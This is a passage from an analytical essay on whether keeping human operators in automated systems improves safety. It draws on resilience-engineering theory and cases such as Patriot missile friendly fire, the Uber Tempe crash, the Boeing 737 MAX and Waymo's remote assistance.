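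An employer therefore can't easily prevent people's errors without also making them worse at recovering from failures. Strict procedures may lower q, the chance that a person spoils a sound operation, but raise r, the chance that the person doesn't recover from a failure. Rules can also cause harm directly. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow of cooling water partly because they had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill.

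Hollnagel and Dekker claim that no system would function without human variability. Their case studies show that people fill gaps in a design, but do not show how often people also create them.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist Ashby set out a result that helps to explain why a fixed set of responses may not be enough. Suppose a water tank loses between 0 and 5 units of water an hour, and a pump has to replace them. The controller can measure the loss, but it can choose only among the settings its designer provided. The table shows how the level changes with two, three or six settings.

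| Water lost | Pump adds 0 or 3 | Pump adds 0, 2 or 4 | Pump adds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With two settings, the six disturbances lead to three different outcomes. With three settings they lead to two, and only with six does the level always stay the same. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, provided that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. This is because at least one response must be used for D/R or more disturbances, each of which then has a different outcome.

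If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction. The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) is the variety of disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of responses. K stands for buffering, which weakens disturbances without any response. For example, a wider tank is a buffer because the same loss of water lowers its level less.

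Designers can give a machine a response to each disturbance they foresee, and a person may be able to add others. Fitts and colleagues made a similar argument about improvisation in 1951. But the law of requisite variety sets only a minimum number of responses. It does not show that a person will pick the right one, and an operator whose only control is a stop button adds only one response.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that it could cause designers to miss options. One such option is a single response that works against many disturbances. Brandner's escape system for Mercury responded to a huge number of possible rocket failures by separating the capsule, which was meant to produce the same outcome each time. This violates the proviso about outcomes, so the counting argument doesn't apply. Requisite variety is therefore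 a better reason for keeping a person in a system that has to continue its task than in one that can stop.

### Completing the design

Jens Rasmussen and L. P. Goodstein, of the Risø national laboratory in Denmark, made a similar argument about industrial plants in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (1987). They argued that designers cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance and so need a "representative on site", the operator, who completes the design for the situation that has come up. Bainbridge had complained that operators get whatever tasks the designer could not automate. Rasmussen and Goodstein accepted that this would happen and asked what operators would need in order to do those tasks well.

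Their main answer was the reasons behind the design. They described a plant at several levels, with physical parts at the bottom, functions in the middle, and purposes at the top. The level above explains why something is there, and the level below explains how it works. In a serious disturbance, operators should first consider the consequences for the whole plant and whether to shut it down, then whether other equipment could do the same job. They should usually look for the broken part last.

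Manuals usually explain how a plant works but seldom why its designers built it that way. Rasmussen and Goodstein found that the reasons were often hard to recover even from the supplier, because the person who knew them had moved to another job and someone had to search the minutes of old meetings. Operators need these reasons when deciding whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks certain actions to prevent an accident. If they don't know which accident it prevents, they can't tell whether overriding it is safe.

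Operators with written emergency instructions still need judgment, because real events are more varied than the categories a designer can analyse in advance, and some equipment named in the instructions may be out of service for repair. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that expecting operators merely to carry out preplanned actions would be unreliable. They also doubted the computerised alarm analysis that engineers proposed after Three Mile Island. They thought it might give trivial answers in common situations and wrong ones in rare events, and so lose the operators' confidence.

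Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted the computer to help operators do their own engineering analysis. If a tank's instruments show more water entering than leaving while the level stays constant, either an instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking. A computer can point out the mismatch without a list of possible accidents and leave the operators to decide what to do. The idea is attractive because it does not depend on the designer's foresight. But they reported no experiment showing that operators with such a display would recover from more failures, and they accepted that real plants would have to combine it with automatic protection and prepared instructions.

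### From argument to principle

Systems engineers turned these arguments into an explicit rule. In *Towards a conceptual framework for resilience engineering*, Madni and Jackson (2009) observed that people tend to blame accidents on human error, although research more often finds organisational factors behind them. They offered heuristics for building systems that avoid accidents through anticipation, survive disruptions through recovery and grow through adaptation. Jackson credits the human-in-the-loop principle to this paper. Its usual wording, from Jackson and Ferris (2013) in *Resilience principles for engineered systems*, is that a system should always include a human "when there is a need for human cognition".

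That condition is nearly circular, because the principle helps only engineers who already know that a system needs human cognition, and they hardly need it. DomPrep's *Resilience Principles*, an article that Jackson wrote for emergency planners, has a more useful version, which calls for enough capable people to be immediately available to handle unanticipated disruptions. Its example is a nuclear power plant. A planner can at least check how many people are on duty and how long they would take to respond. These people may well be on the loop rather than in it, so the principle covers more than its name suggests.

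In Jackson's list, three supporting rules come with the principle, all drawn at least partly from Billings:

- Humans should have final decision-making authority unless conditions preclude it.
- Humans should preferably perform a function themselves, when conditions are acceptable.
- Designers should use standard strategies to reduce human error.

The exception in the rule on authority is important because the X-15's dampers, for instance, had to react faster than any pilot could, so giving the pilot final authority over each correction would have been useless. The preference for human performance keeps people practised and informed, which Bainbridge would have welcomed. But it makes the person the default even where a machine does the job better, and "acceptable" could mean almost anything. The rule on human error limits the damage. Together the three rules are meant to lower both r and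 q, but they do not specify what to do when lowering one raises the other.

The human-in-the-loop principle is one of 14 primary principles, which Jackson considers applicable to the broadest range of systems. Another 20 supporting principles apply in more limited conditions. The primary principles include absorption (withstanding a disturbance up to some limit), physical and functional redundancy, loose coupling to slow the spread of failures, and repair. Some of the other principles also rely on people. For instance, the "neutral state" principle is that people should delay acting until they can judge what to do, which guards against the hasty interventions that raise q.

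Jackson and Ferris compared the principles with experts' recommendations after particular cases in fire protection, aviation, railways and power distribution, and with what had happened in those cases. The comparison shows that experts find the principles useful. It doesn't count the missions that people saved and lost, which Nagel had tried to do for the X-15.

SEBoK, the current guide to systems engineering by Brtis and colleagues, still includes the principle as "human participation", one of about fifty techniques for resilience. The entry describes human thinking as agile and adaptable but omits the condition for when a system needs people, although the guide's glossary still includes it.

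### Flight 1549

Jackson's main example is US Airways Flight 1549, which hit a flock of geese while climbing out of LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. Aircraft engines can withstand birds only up to a certain size, and these geese were too big, so both engines lost nearly all their thrust. In Jackson's terms, the event exceeded the limit of the absorption principle, so survival depended on other principles.

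One was functional redundancy. The aircraft had other sources of electrical power, including a small turbine in the tail that the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started almost at once. This kept the electronic flight controls working normally, including their automatic protection against stalling. The other was the human in the loop. Thorpe describes how Sullenberger considered returning to LaGuardia, flying to Teterboro in New Jersey or landing in the Hudson River. He chose the river, and the crew landed with the wings level and the nose slightly raised, close to boats that could pick people up.

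The aircraft was lost, but all 155 people on board survived. Jackson calls this satisficing, reaching an acceptable result when full recovery is impossible. As on the X-15, the pilot and the redundant equipment depended on each other. Without power, the crew would have had much less control over the aircraft, and the autopilot could not have chosen to land on a river.

Flight 1549 was unusually well suited to a human backup. The crew noticed and diagnosed the failure almost immediately, because both engines had just lost thrust. The hard part was deciding where to go and landing there within about three and a half minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island had hours to respond, but their instruments were misleading. A success like Flight 1549 is therefore poor evidence of how often people recover from failures that are hard to see.

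Thorpe attributed the success to "Human Serendipity". Sullenberger had experience as a fighter and glider pilot, the weather was good, and the aircraft carried equipment for landing on water. An airline can provide the equipment, but it can't control the weather and would struggle to find a glider pilot for every flight. Jackson also chose the case knowing how it ended, so it can illustrate his principles but doesn't test them.

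He also gives an example of improvisation by an organisation instead of a crew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities in New York put together a makeshift power system and restored electricity within five hours.

### The weakness in each principle

Jackson acknowledges that most of the principles on the list are heuristics, meaning practices that experts have adopted because they usually work. Each has a vulnerability, so following it may sometimes cause a failure. A duplicate computer, for example, may run the same faulty software as the original. The DomPrep article adds that principles that rely on people are especially vulnerable.

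Jackson's remedy is another principle, defence in depth, which means having two or more ways to address the same weakness. The article's example is Metrolink, the Los Angeles commuter railway. In 2008 a Metrolink driver who had been texting passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The railway now monitors its cabs and has automatic equipment that can stop a train before a collision. This uses a machine to back up the person, much as Fitts and colleagues had recommended.

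The earlier calculation shows how much such a check can help. In a million operations, the better machine fails 100 times on its own. An operator who misses a tenth of those failures and spoils one sound operation in a thousand raises the total to about 1,010. An automatic check that stops 95 percent of the operator's harmful actions cuts the number of spoiled operations to about 50. With the 10 missed failures, the total is about 60, which is lower than the 100 failures without an operator.

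But a check that blocks unusual actions may also block an unusual rescue. If it prevents half of the operator's rescues, the operator recovers only 45 failures and leaves 55. With the 50 spoiled operations, the total is 105, slightly worse than the machine alone. Scott Carpenter met this problem on his Mercury flight, when the limits meant to stop the braking rockets from firing at the wrong angle would have kept them from firing at all, but he could bypass them. Defence in depth therefore needs some way for the person to override the check, which brings back part of the risk the check was meant to remove.

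### When the instruments may be lying

Most early arguments for a human backup concerned broken parts and accidents. After 2001, American engineers also had to consider deliberate attacks on power grids, refineries and other infrastructure. *Human Factors and Data Fusion as Part of Control Systems Resilience* (Gertman, 2009), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, examined what operators could do when an attacker had corrupted a control system's data.

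An automatic controller that diagnoses faults and corrects them precisely may be useless if its measurements are false. Gertman wanted people to recognise patterns and consult other specialists when no procedure covered the situation. He also saw that an attacker might have made the operator's "window on the world" misleading, in which case the operator would fail for the same reason as the controller.

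Gertman proposed research on data fusion, which combines many sources into one picture. In one robotics study he cites, people steered a robot faster and with fewer collisions using a single three-dimensional display than using several windows they had to combine in their heads. Fusion could help in an emergency, when operators have the most data and the least time. Gertman mentions the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami, in which the crew became absorbed in one problem and failed to monitor their other instruments.

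Combining sensor readings into one smooth picture can hide the disagreements between sensors that would reveal an attack. Rasmussen and Goodstein's suggestion of checking measurements against the balance of mass and energy would help only if the attacker's false readings violated that balance. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while feeding recorded normal readings to the monitoring system. Operators who trusted their screens would have seen nothing wrong. They needed a source of information that the attacker could not reach, such as the sound of the machines.

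Gertman also admitted that nobody had measured how well people perform in these conditions. Engineers already estimated human error by taking a base rate and adjusting it for factors such as stress and the quality of procedures, but the data came from older control rooms and did not properly account for fused displays. The operator's part in resilient control was still largely unproven, and he called for experiments with people in realistic simulations.

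### Is the operator part of the system?

To calculate a system's reliability, engineers first have to decide what belongs to the system. In about 2009, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly took up this question for drones and other autonomous vehicles in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*. Engineers can treat the operator as part of the system or as something outside it, like the weather.

Whether the operator is counted as part of the system can change how safe it appears. Suppose a vehicle fails to avoid an obstacle in 1 percent of its operations. If the operator is outside the system, its designers may write that the operator will prevent a collision and analyse the hazard no further. If the operator is inside, they have to estimate how often the operator will miss an obstacle or swerve unnecessarily. With the values of r and q from the first example, failures fall to about 0.2 percent,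 not to zero. Alexander and colleagues warned against using "the operator will prevent that" as the answer to every hazard. In *Human Resilience*, Risser (2011) made the same complaint about rigid systems, whose designers tacitly expect people to supply all the resilience.

Alexander and colleagues distinguished seven roles for people:

- standing by to intervene for safety
- doing tasks the machine cannot do
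- supplying general intelligence
- communicating between the machine and other people
- maintaining the machine
- working alongside it
- rescuing it when it gets stuck

A drone with no pilot on board can still put people at risk. One cited case is a British officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a crashed drone.

They agreed with resilience engineers that following a procedure takes interpretation, and that removing people would remove the general intelligence this requires. They thought the machines of 2009 came nowhere near replacing that intelligence, but they also doubted that people could supply it just by standing by. They noted that a drone supervisor's job is closer to a power plant operator's than a pilot's, and has the problems of attention and lost practice that Bainbridge had described.

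Alexander and colleagues' practical suggestion was to analyse the machine and one responsible operator together as a "Combined Autonomous System". From outside, this system looks the same as a vehicle with a pilot on board, so the same safety requirements can apply. The approach also suits laws that require someone to be in charge. But a single responsible operator is an obvious person to blame after an accident, which may discourage investigators from looking at the design or the organisation. Alexander and colleagues preferred to model the whole system, with all its people and machines, though they knew of no textbook that would teach a beginner how.

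Whichever boundary engineers draw, they should start by analysing the machine without any operator who is there purely for safety. They can then see which hazards remain and give the operator only the jobs the machine leaves undone.

### Graceful extensibility

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018), one of the editors of the 2006 book, tried to define the book's concept of resilience more exactly. The paper distinguishes graceful extensibility from two other meanings of resilience. Rebound is the ability to return to normal after a disruption, and robustness is the ability to absorb a wider range of disruptions. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when events go beyond the range the designers planned for. Its opposite is brittleness. A brittle system works well up to its limits and then suddenly collapses.

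A hospital emergency department with twenty beds becomes more robust if it adds ten. It rebounds if it is back to normal the morning after a major accident. It shows graceful extensibility if the staff see the beds filling up and, before they run out, call in colleagues, postpone other work and turn a corridor into a ward. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post about software failures, applies the idea to engineers who face a fault that nobody has seen before. The system of software and people has not failed if the engineers can work out a change that gets the failed software running again.

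Woods adds an important condition to the resilience argument, insisting that the ability to recognise a misfit between the plan and the situation, and to change what one is doing, must exist before the surprise. Besides being in the control room, a person needs spare time, help from others and permission to depart from the plan, all of which cost money while nothing is going wrong. Thorpe, by contrast, listed smaller crews among the benefits of well-designed human-machine interfaces. A company that uses automation to cut its staff to the minimum may remove the people it would need to call in when something goes wrong.

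Woods's general theory assumes that resources are finite and that change never stops. It contains ten statements that he called "proto-theorems" because they still needed empirical testing. Designers can use them to decide what to look for, but not to calculate the probability that a particular crew will manage to extend its capacity to adapt.

### Can anyone measure it?

Resilience is difficult to measure because the most interesting events are those nobody has foreseen. Brtis and colleagues recommend the expected availability of the required capability if engineers must use a single measure. To calculate it, engineers list possible adversities, estimate how likely each is and how well the system would cope, and average the coping estimates, weighted by likelihood. This works for floods and engine failures, but the list can't include unforeseen events. The calculation therefore omits a person's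 ability to handle such events, which is the reason designers are supposed to keep a human in the loop.

Jackson thinks the best measurements come from computer simulations of a specific design and a specific threat, which have the same limitation. Real events would be more convincing, but he notes that very few systems have met the threat their designers predicted. For a system that engineers are still improving, he suggests compiling experts' recommendations and counting how often each appears. This shows which principles experts favour, but not whether a particular operator could recover anything.

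In *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009) proposed measuring resilience by dividing the number of errors that a person or robot recovers by the number that either makes. They reported Hollnagel and Woods's earlier view that engineers can measure only the potential for resilience, not resilience itself. The ratio is easy to calculate in an experiment, but it can give a worse system a higher score. A team that makes 1,000 errors and recovers 900 scores 0.9, while one that makes ten and recovers five scores only 0.5, even though it leaves five errors uncorrected instead of 100.

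*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, by Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, later compared measures of how teams adapted with how well they performed. In two experiments, teams of people and a supposedly autonomous teammate operated a simulated drone and had to cope with failures planned by the researchers. Such experiments can show which teams adapt well, but not how a team would handle a failure that neither it nor the researchers had anticipated.

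### Old ideas under a new name

Much of resilience engineering is old. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues described human flexibility as insurance against breakdown. Redundancy and safety margins are much older than the 2006 book, and Jackson credits many of his principles to safety research from the 1990s. Their age doesn't make these principles wrong, but renaming them adds no evidence that people recover from more failures than they cause.

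Hollnagel gave the name Safety-I to the usual effort to prevent things from going wrong, and recommended Safety-II, which studies and supports what goes right. Leveson, another of the book's editors, harshly criticized this direction in *Safety III* (2020), where she argues that Safety-I is a straw man and that Safety-II is "a giant step backward". In her experience, Safety-II contains practices from industries that have many accidents and usually blame the operators.

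Leveson considers resilience, flexibility and adaptability important goals, but expects other engineering methods to achieve them more reliably. Her objection is strongest where designers use human adaptability as a reason to leave a hazard in place. Hollnagel and Dekker don't recommend this, and they criticise designers who treat people as faulty components. But a manager could easily take their claim that people make imperfect systems work as a reason not to fix those systems.

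## Human backup in deployed autonomous systems, 2003–2026

Since 2003, the designers and owners of several automatic systems have left hazards in place because a person was there to deal with them. How well this worked depended on what the person was meant to catch, what they could see, how much time they had to respond and what other options they had.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects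 are easier to misidentify.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether this was a false alarm. They sent the standard radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

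Friendly aircraft could identify themselves with either an encrypted or an unencrypted code. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, with no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not check the unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. They had no wider picture of the airspace that would have shown them a friendly aircraft returning.

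The crew's check was also less independent than it looked, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile. When the crew relied on it too, they were partly counting the same evidence twice.

The crew's best alternative was to wait, since the British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and a crew that waits when the missile is real may not survive. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

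The advice to trust the system suited a war with fewer friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but those two shootdowns were 18 percent of its 11 engagements. When friends outnumber enemies by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the alarms. The crew needed to know how often an alarm was false, and they couldn't work that out from the system's overall accuracy alone.

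### The second look

After the Tornado accident, commanders tried to give people more control by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers allowed the system to fire at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

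The official summary gives a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the command centre had ordered the launch. Each report made people at the other sites more confident. On either account, the people involved had less protection than they thought. A second battery adds little protection if it has the same kind of radar and software and can make the same mistake, nor does a standby switch help much when the person using it has forgotten what it will do.

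The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the risk of another friendly shootdown, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay remained unknown.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley was less hopeful. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot had been used in automatic mode, the Army had reduced the training and experience of its crews. A general described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless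 of the rules on human control.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, blame a design approach that keeps people only as a "subsystem of last resort", which leads to the takeover problems Bainbridge had described. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that training did not get much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

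*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement. It argues that the Army could not have prevented the malfunction by improving its culture, because the cause was a disconnect between Patriot's users and its software contractors. The two explanations are compatible, since Hawley also complains that the automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement, and training cannot add more.

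### The Uber crash in Tempe

In the Patriot cases, people had to stop a machine from acting wrongly, whereas Uber's test drivers had to act when the machine did not. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's automated cars, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The table draws on the timeline in the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

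| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay still | Was looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Was looking down |
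| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Found that it could no longer steer round her, and held off braking for a second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that the pedestrian was moving across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

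Uber had added the one-second delay because the software's false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, if braking within the software's limits could not prevent the crash, the car would not brake hard to make it less severe.

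A rough calculation shows that the operator could have prevented the crash only by seeing the pedestrian herself. At 44 miles per hour, the car travelled about 20 metres every second. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 21 metres, so she had to be braking fully at least 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. If she needed 1.5 seconds to react, she had to recognise the danger at least 2.6 seconds ahead. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded its alert at 0.2 seconds.

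The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Uber operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. The company had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

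Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during testing to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, who had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. The X-15 had benefited most from having a pilot and spare equipment together, but in Tempe Uber relied on one operator after removing the equipment and the colleague that could have backed her up.

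After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and let its own software brake hard to make a crash less severe. Most of these changes made the machine handle emergencies better, so less depended on the operator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying attention and had minutes to respond. Boeing had given the aircraft a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly moved the tailplane to push the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

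Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. In a separate report in September 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. They could pull back on the control column, use the electric trim switches to move the tailplane back, and if necessary use two cutout switches to disconnect the tailplane's motor. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tailplane, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would make MCAS move it.

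On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to find the important problem among several that seemed urgent. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. It had also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but a US congressional investigation later reported that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

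The evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same failure in the same aircraft. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 never used the switches, although the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tailplane back by hand. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

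Three flights are too few to estimate r, the chance that a crew fails to recover, but two failures in three is far more than Boeing had assumed. The two crews that failed did so at different steps in the earlier breakdown of r into noticing, diagnosing and acting. Both noticed that something was wrong. The crew of Flight 610 did not diagnose it, while the Ethiopian crew found the right switches but could not complete the recovery. Training in the switches alone would have helped the first crew more than the second.

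Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. These changes make a failure less likely and give the crew a better chance of surviving one.

### Counting what pilots put right

The MAX accidents led to long investigations, but a crew that deals with a fault and lands normally usually attracts no attention. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to show how much is missed when such flights are overlooked.

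Airliners made about 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016. A working group of government and industry experts had found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, which would be 48.8 million of these departures. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80 percent of them, a commonly quoted figure, that makes about 310, or one for every 157,000 flights on which pilots dealt with a malfunction.

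The ratio does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they caused. Many malfunctions are minor, and the aircraft might have landed safely if the pilots had ignored them. Nagel had asked what would have happened on each X-15 flight without the pilot, but Holbrook and colleagues did not ask this about each airline flight. They also applied a share observed on some flights to airlines worldwide.

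The estimate is still useful because it shows that pilots prevented more accidents than they contributed to if more than one in every 157,000 of these interventions prevented an accident. If one in 10,000 did, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents over the decade and contributed to about 310. Even that comparison may understate the benefit of having pilots, since some of the 310 accidents followed failed attempts to rescue aircraft that would have crashed anyway.

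But today's airliners are designed for pilots to fly. Although removing the pilots would certainly be disastrous, that is weak evidence about the safety of an aircraft designed to fly without them. The count supports keeping pilots in the present fleet much more strongly than it supports putting them in every future aircraft.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have proposed a smaller change, in which one pilot would fly the cruise phase of a long flight alone while the other rested away from the controls. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, and the airline would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls this extended minimum-crew operations and commissioned a study of its risks, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

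The researchers reported in 2025 that they could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two with current cockpit designs. Nobody would check the pilot's decisions for mistakes or notice if the pilot became ill or fell asleep, and a trip to the toilet would leave the cockpit empty. A resting pilot would need time to wake up fully and then work out what was happening, but in an emergency might have only seconds.

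Failing to demonstrate equal safety does not show that the arrangement is dangerous. Cruise is the quietest part of most flights, and the second pilot may have little to do for hours at a time. But the second pilot protects against failures of the first as well as failures of the aircraft, and no current cockpit provides that protection adequately. The agency turned to research on smarter cockpits, which could monitor a pilot's condition and help with the work. Such equipment might eventually make one pilot in the cruise acceptable, but it would also make a flight with two pilots safer. Regulators would then have to decide which of these to use as the standard.

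### Drones under cyberattack

A drone's pilot depends on the ground station's screen, which an attacker may be able to falsify. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that University of Virginia researchers designed to find out how well pilots could recover from such an attack. In the plan, a pilot uses one or two small drones to search enemy territory for injured soldiers. Malicious software secretly changes the points on the route, and a second attack on the pilot's screen hides that the drone is off course.

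The pilot's main protection is Sentinel, a program on a separate computer that looks for inconsistencies in the drone's data. When it detects an attack, Sentinel first responds automatically, then suggests ways to recover. For some of these, it predicts how much of the system would work afterwards and how many minutes the recovery would take, with a margin of error. The pilot might reload the original route, steer by hand, send for another drone, bring the drone home or ignore the warning. The pilot can also test a solution before relying on it, though this takes time.

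A separate computer gives the pilot some of the independence that Gertman's operators lacked. It also leaves the pilot to make decisions that depend on the mission. For example, if the search is nearly complete, it may be better to continue with a damaged drone than to stop for ten minutes to repair it. Sentinel can estimate the repair time, but the pilot may know more about how the delay would affect the injured.

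The first phase varied ten factors, including the terrain, the battery level, the number of drones, whether an attack took place and whether Sentinel raised an alert. Each factor had two settings, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. The researchers chose 12 of them using a Plackett–Burman design, a standard method for estimating the separate effect of each factor from very few trials. Such a small design cannot cleanly separate these effects from the effects of factors in combination. If an alert helps only when the battery is full, for example, the results may be misleading. This is a serious limitation in a study of teamwork, because the benefit of a team depends on how its members affect each other.

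The 12 scenarios also make Sentinel much less useful than a real detector should be. Three have an attack and an alert, three an attack without an alert, three an alert without an attack, and three neither. An alert is therefore equally likely whether or not there is an attack, so a pilot who saw all 12 would have good reason to ignore Sentinel. This balance helps researchers measure how pilots react to misses and false alarms, but they cannot use it to estimate how often a pilot with a good detector would save a mission.

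*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a summary from the Systems Engineering Research Center, which supported the project, describes simulated missions with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. One of the project's hypotheses was that a pilot with Sentinel would choose better solutions than a pilot or an automatic system alone. These are the right comparisons for testing the resilience argument, but the summary gives no figures for them. It also says that future work will show the team's superiority to be "guaranteed" if the system takes account of the pilot's attitude to risk, a result that should not be promised before the experiment is done.

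The project had earlier reported that, without special preparation, operators could not respond to a detected cyberattack in time or reliably choose a good way to recover. They were unfamiliar with the attacks, the recovery technology and how an attacker might respond to it. This finding matters for other systems because a warning, even from an independent source, is only part of what a person needs.

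### Waymo and the power cut

When a driverless Waymo taxi encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and answers or suggests a path. The worker does not steer, and the car's software still handles collision avoidance. As with Sheridan's undersea vehicles, the machine runs the fast control loop and a person the slow one.

The safety record of Waymo's cars is strong evidence that automation does not need a driver on board. By January 2025, the cars had driven 56.7 million miles without one. Waymo's researchers compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Remote staff may account for some of this difference, but they cannot prevent a collision that develops within a second or two. A Waymo car, unlike Uber's test car,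 has to handle such emergencies by itself.

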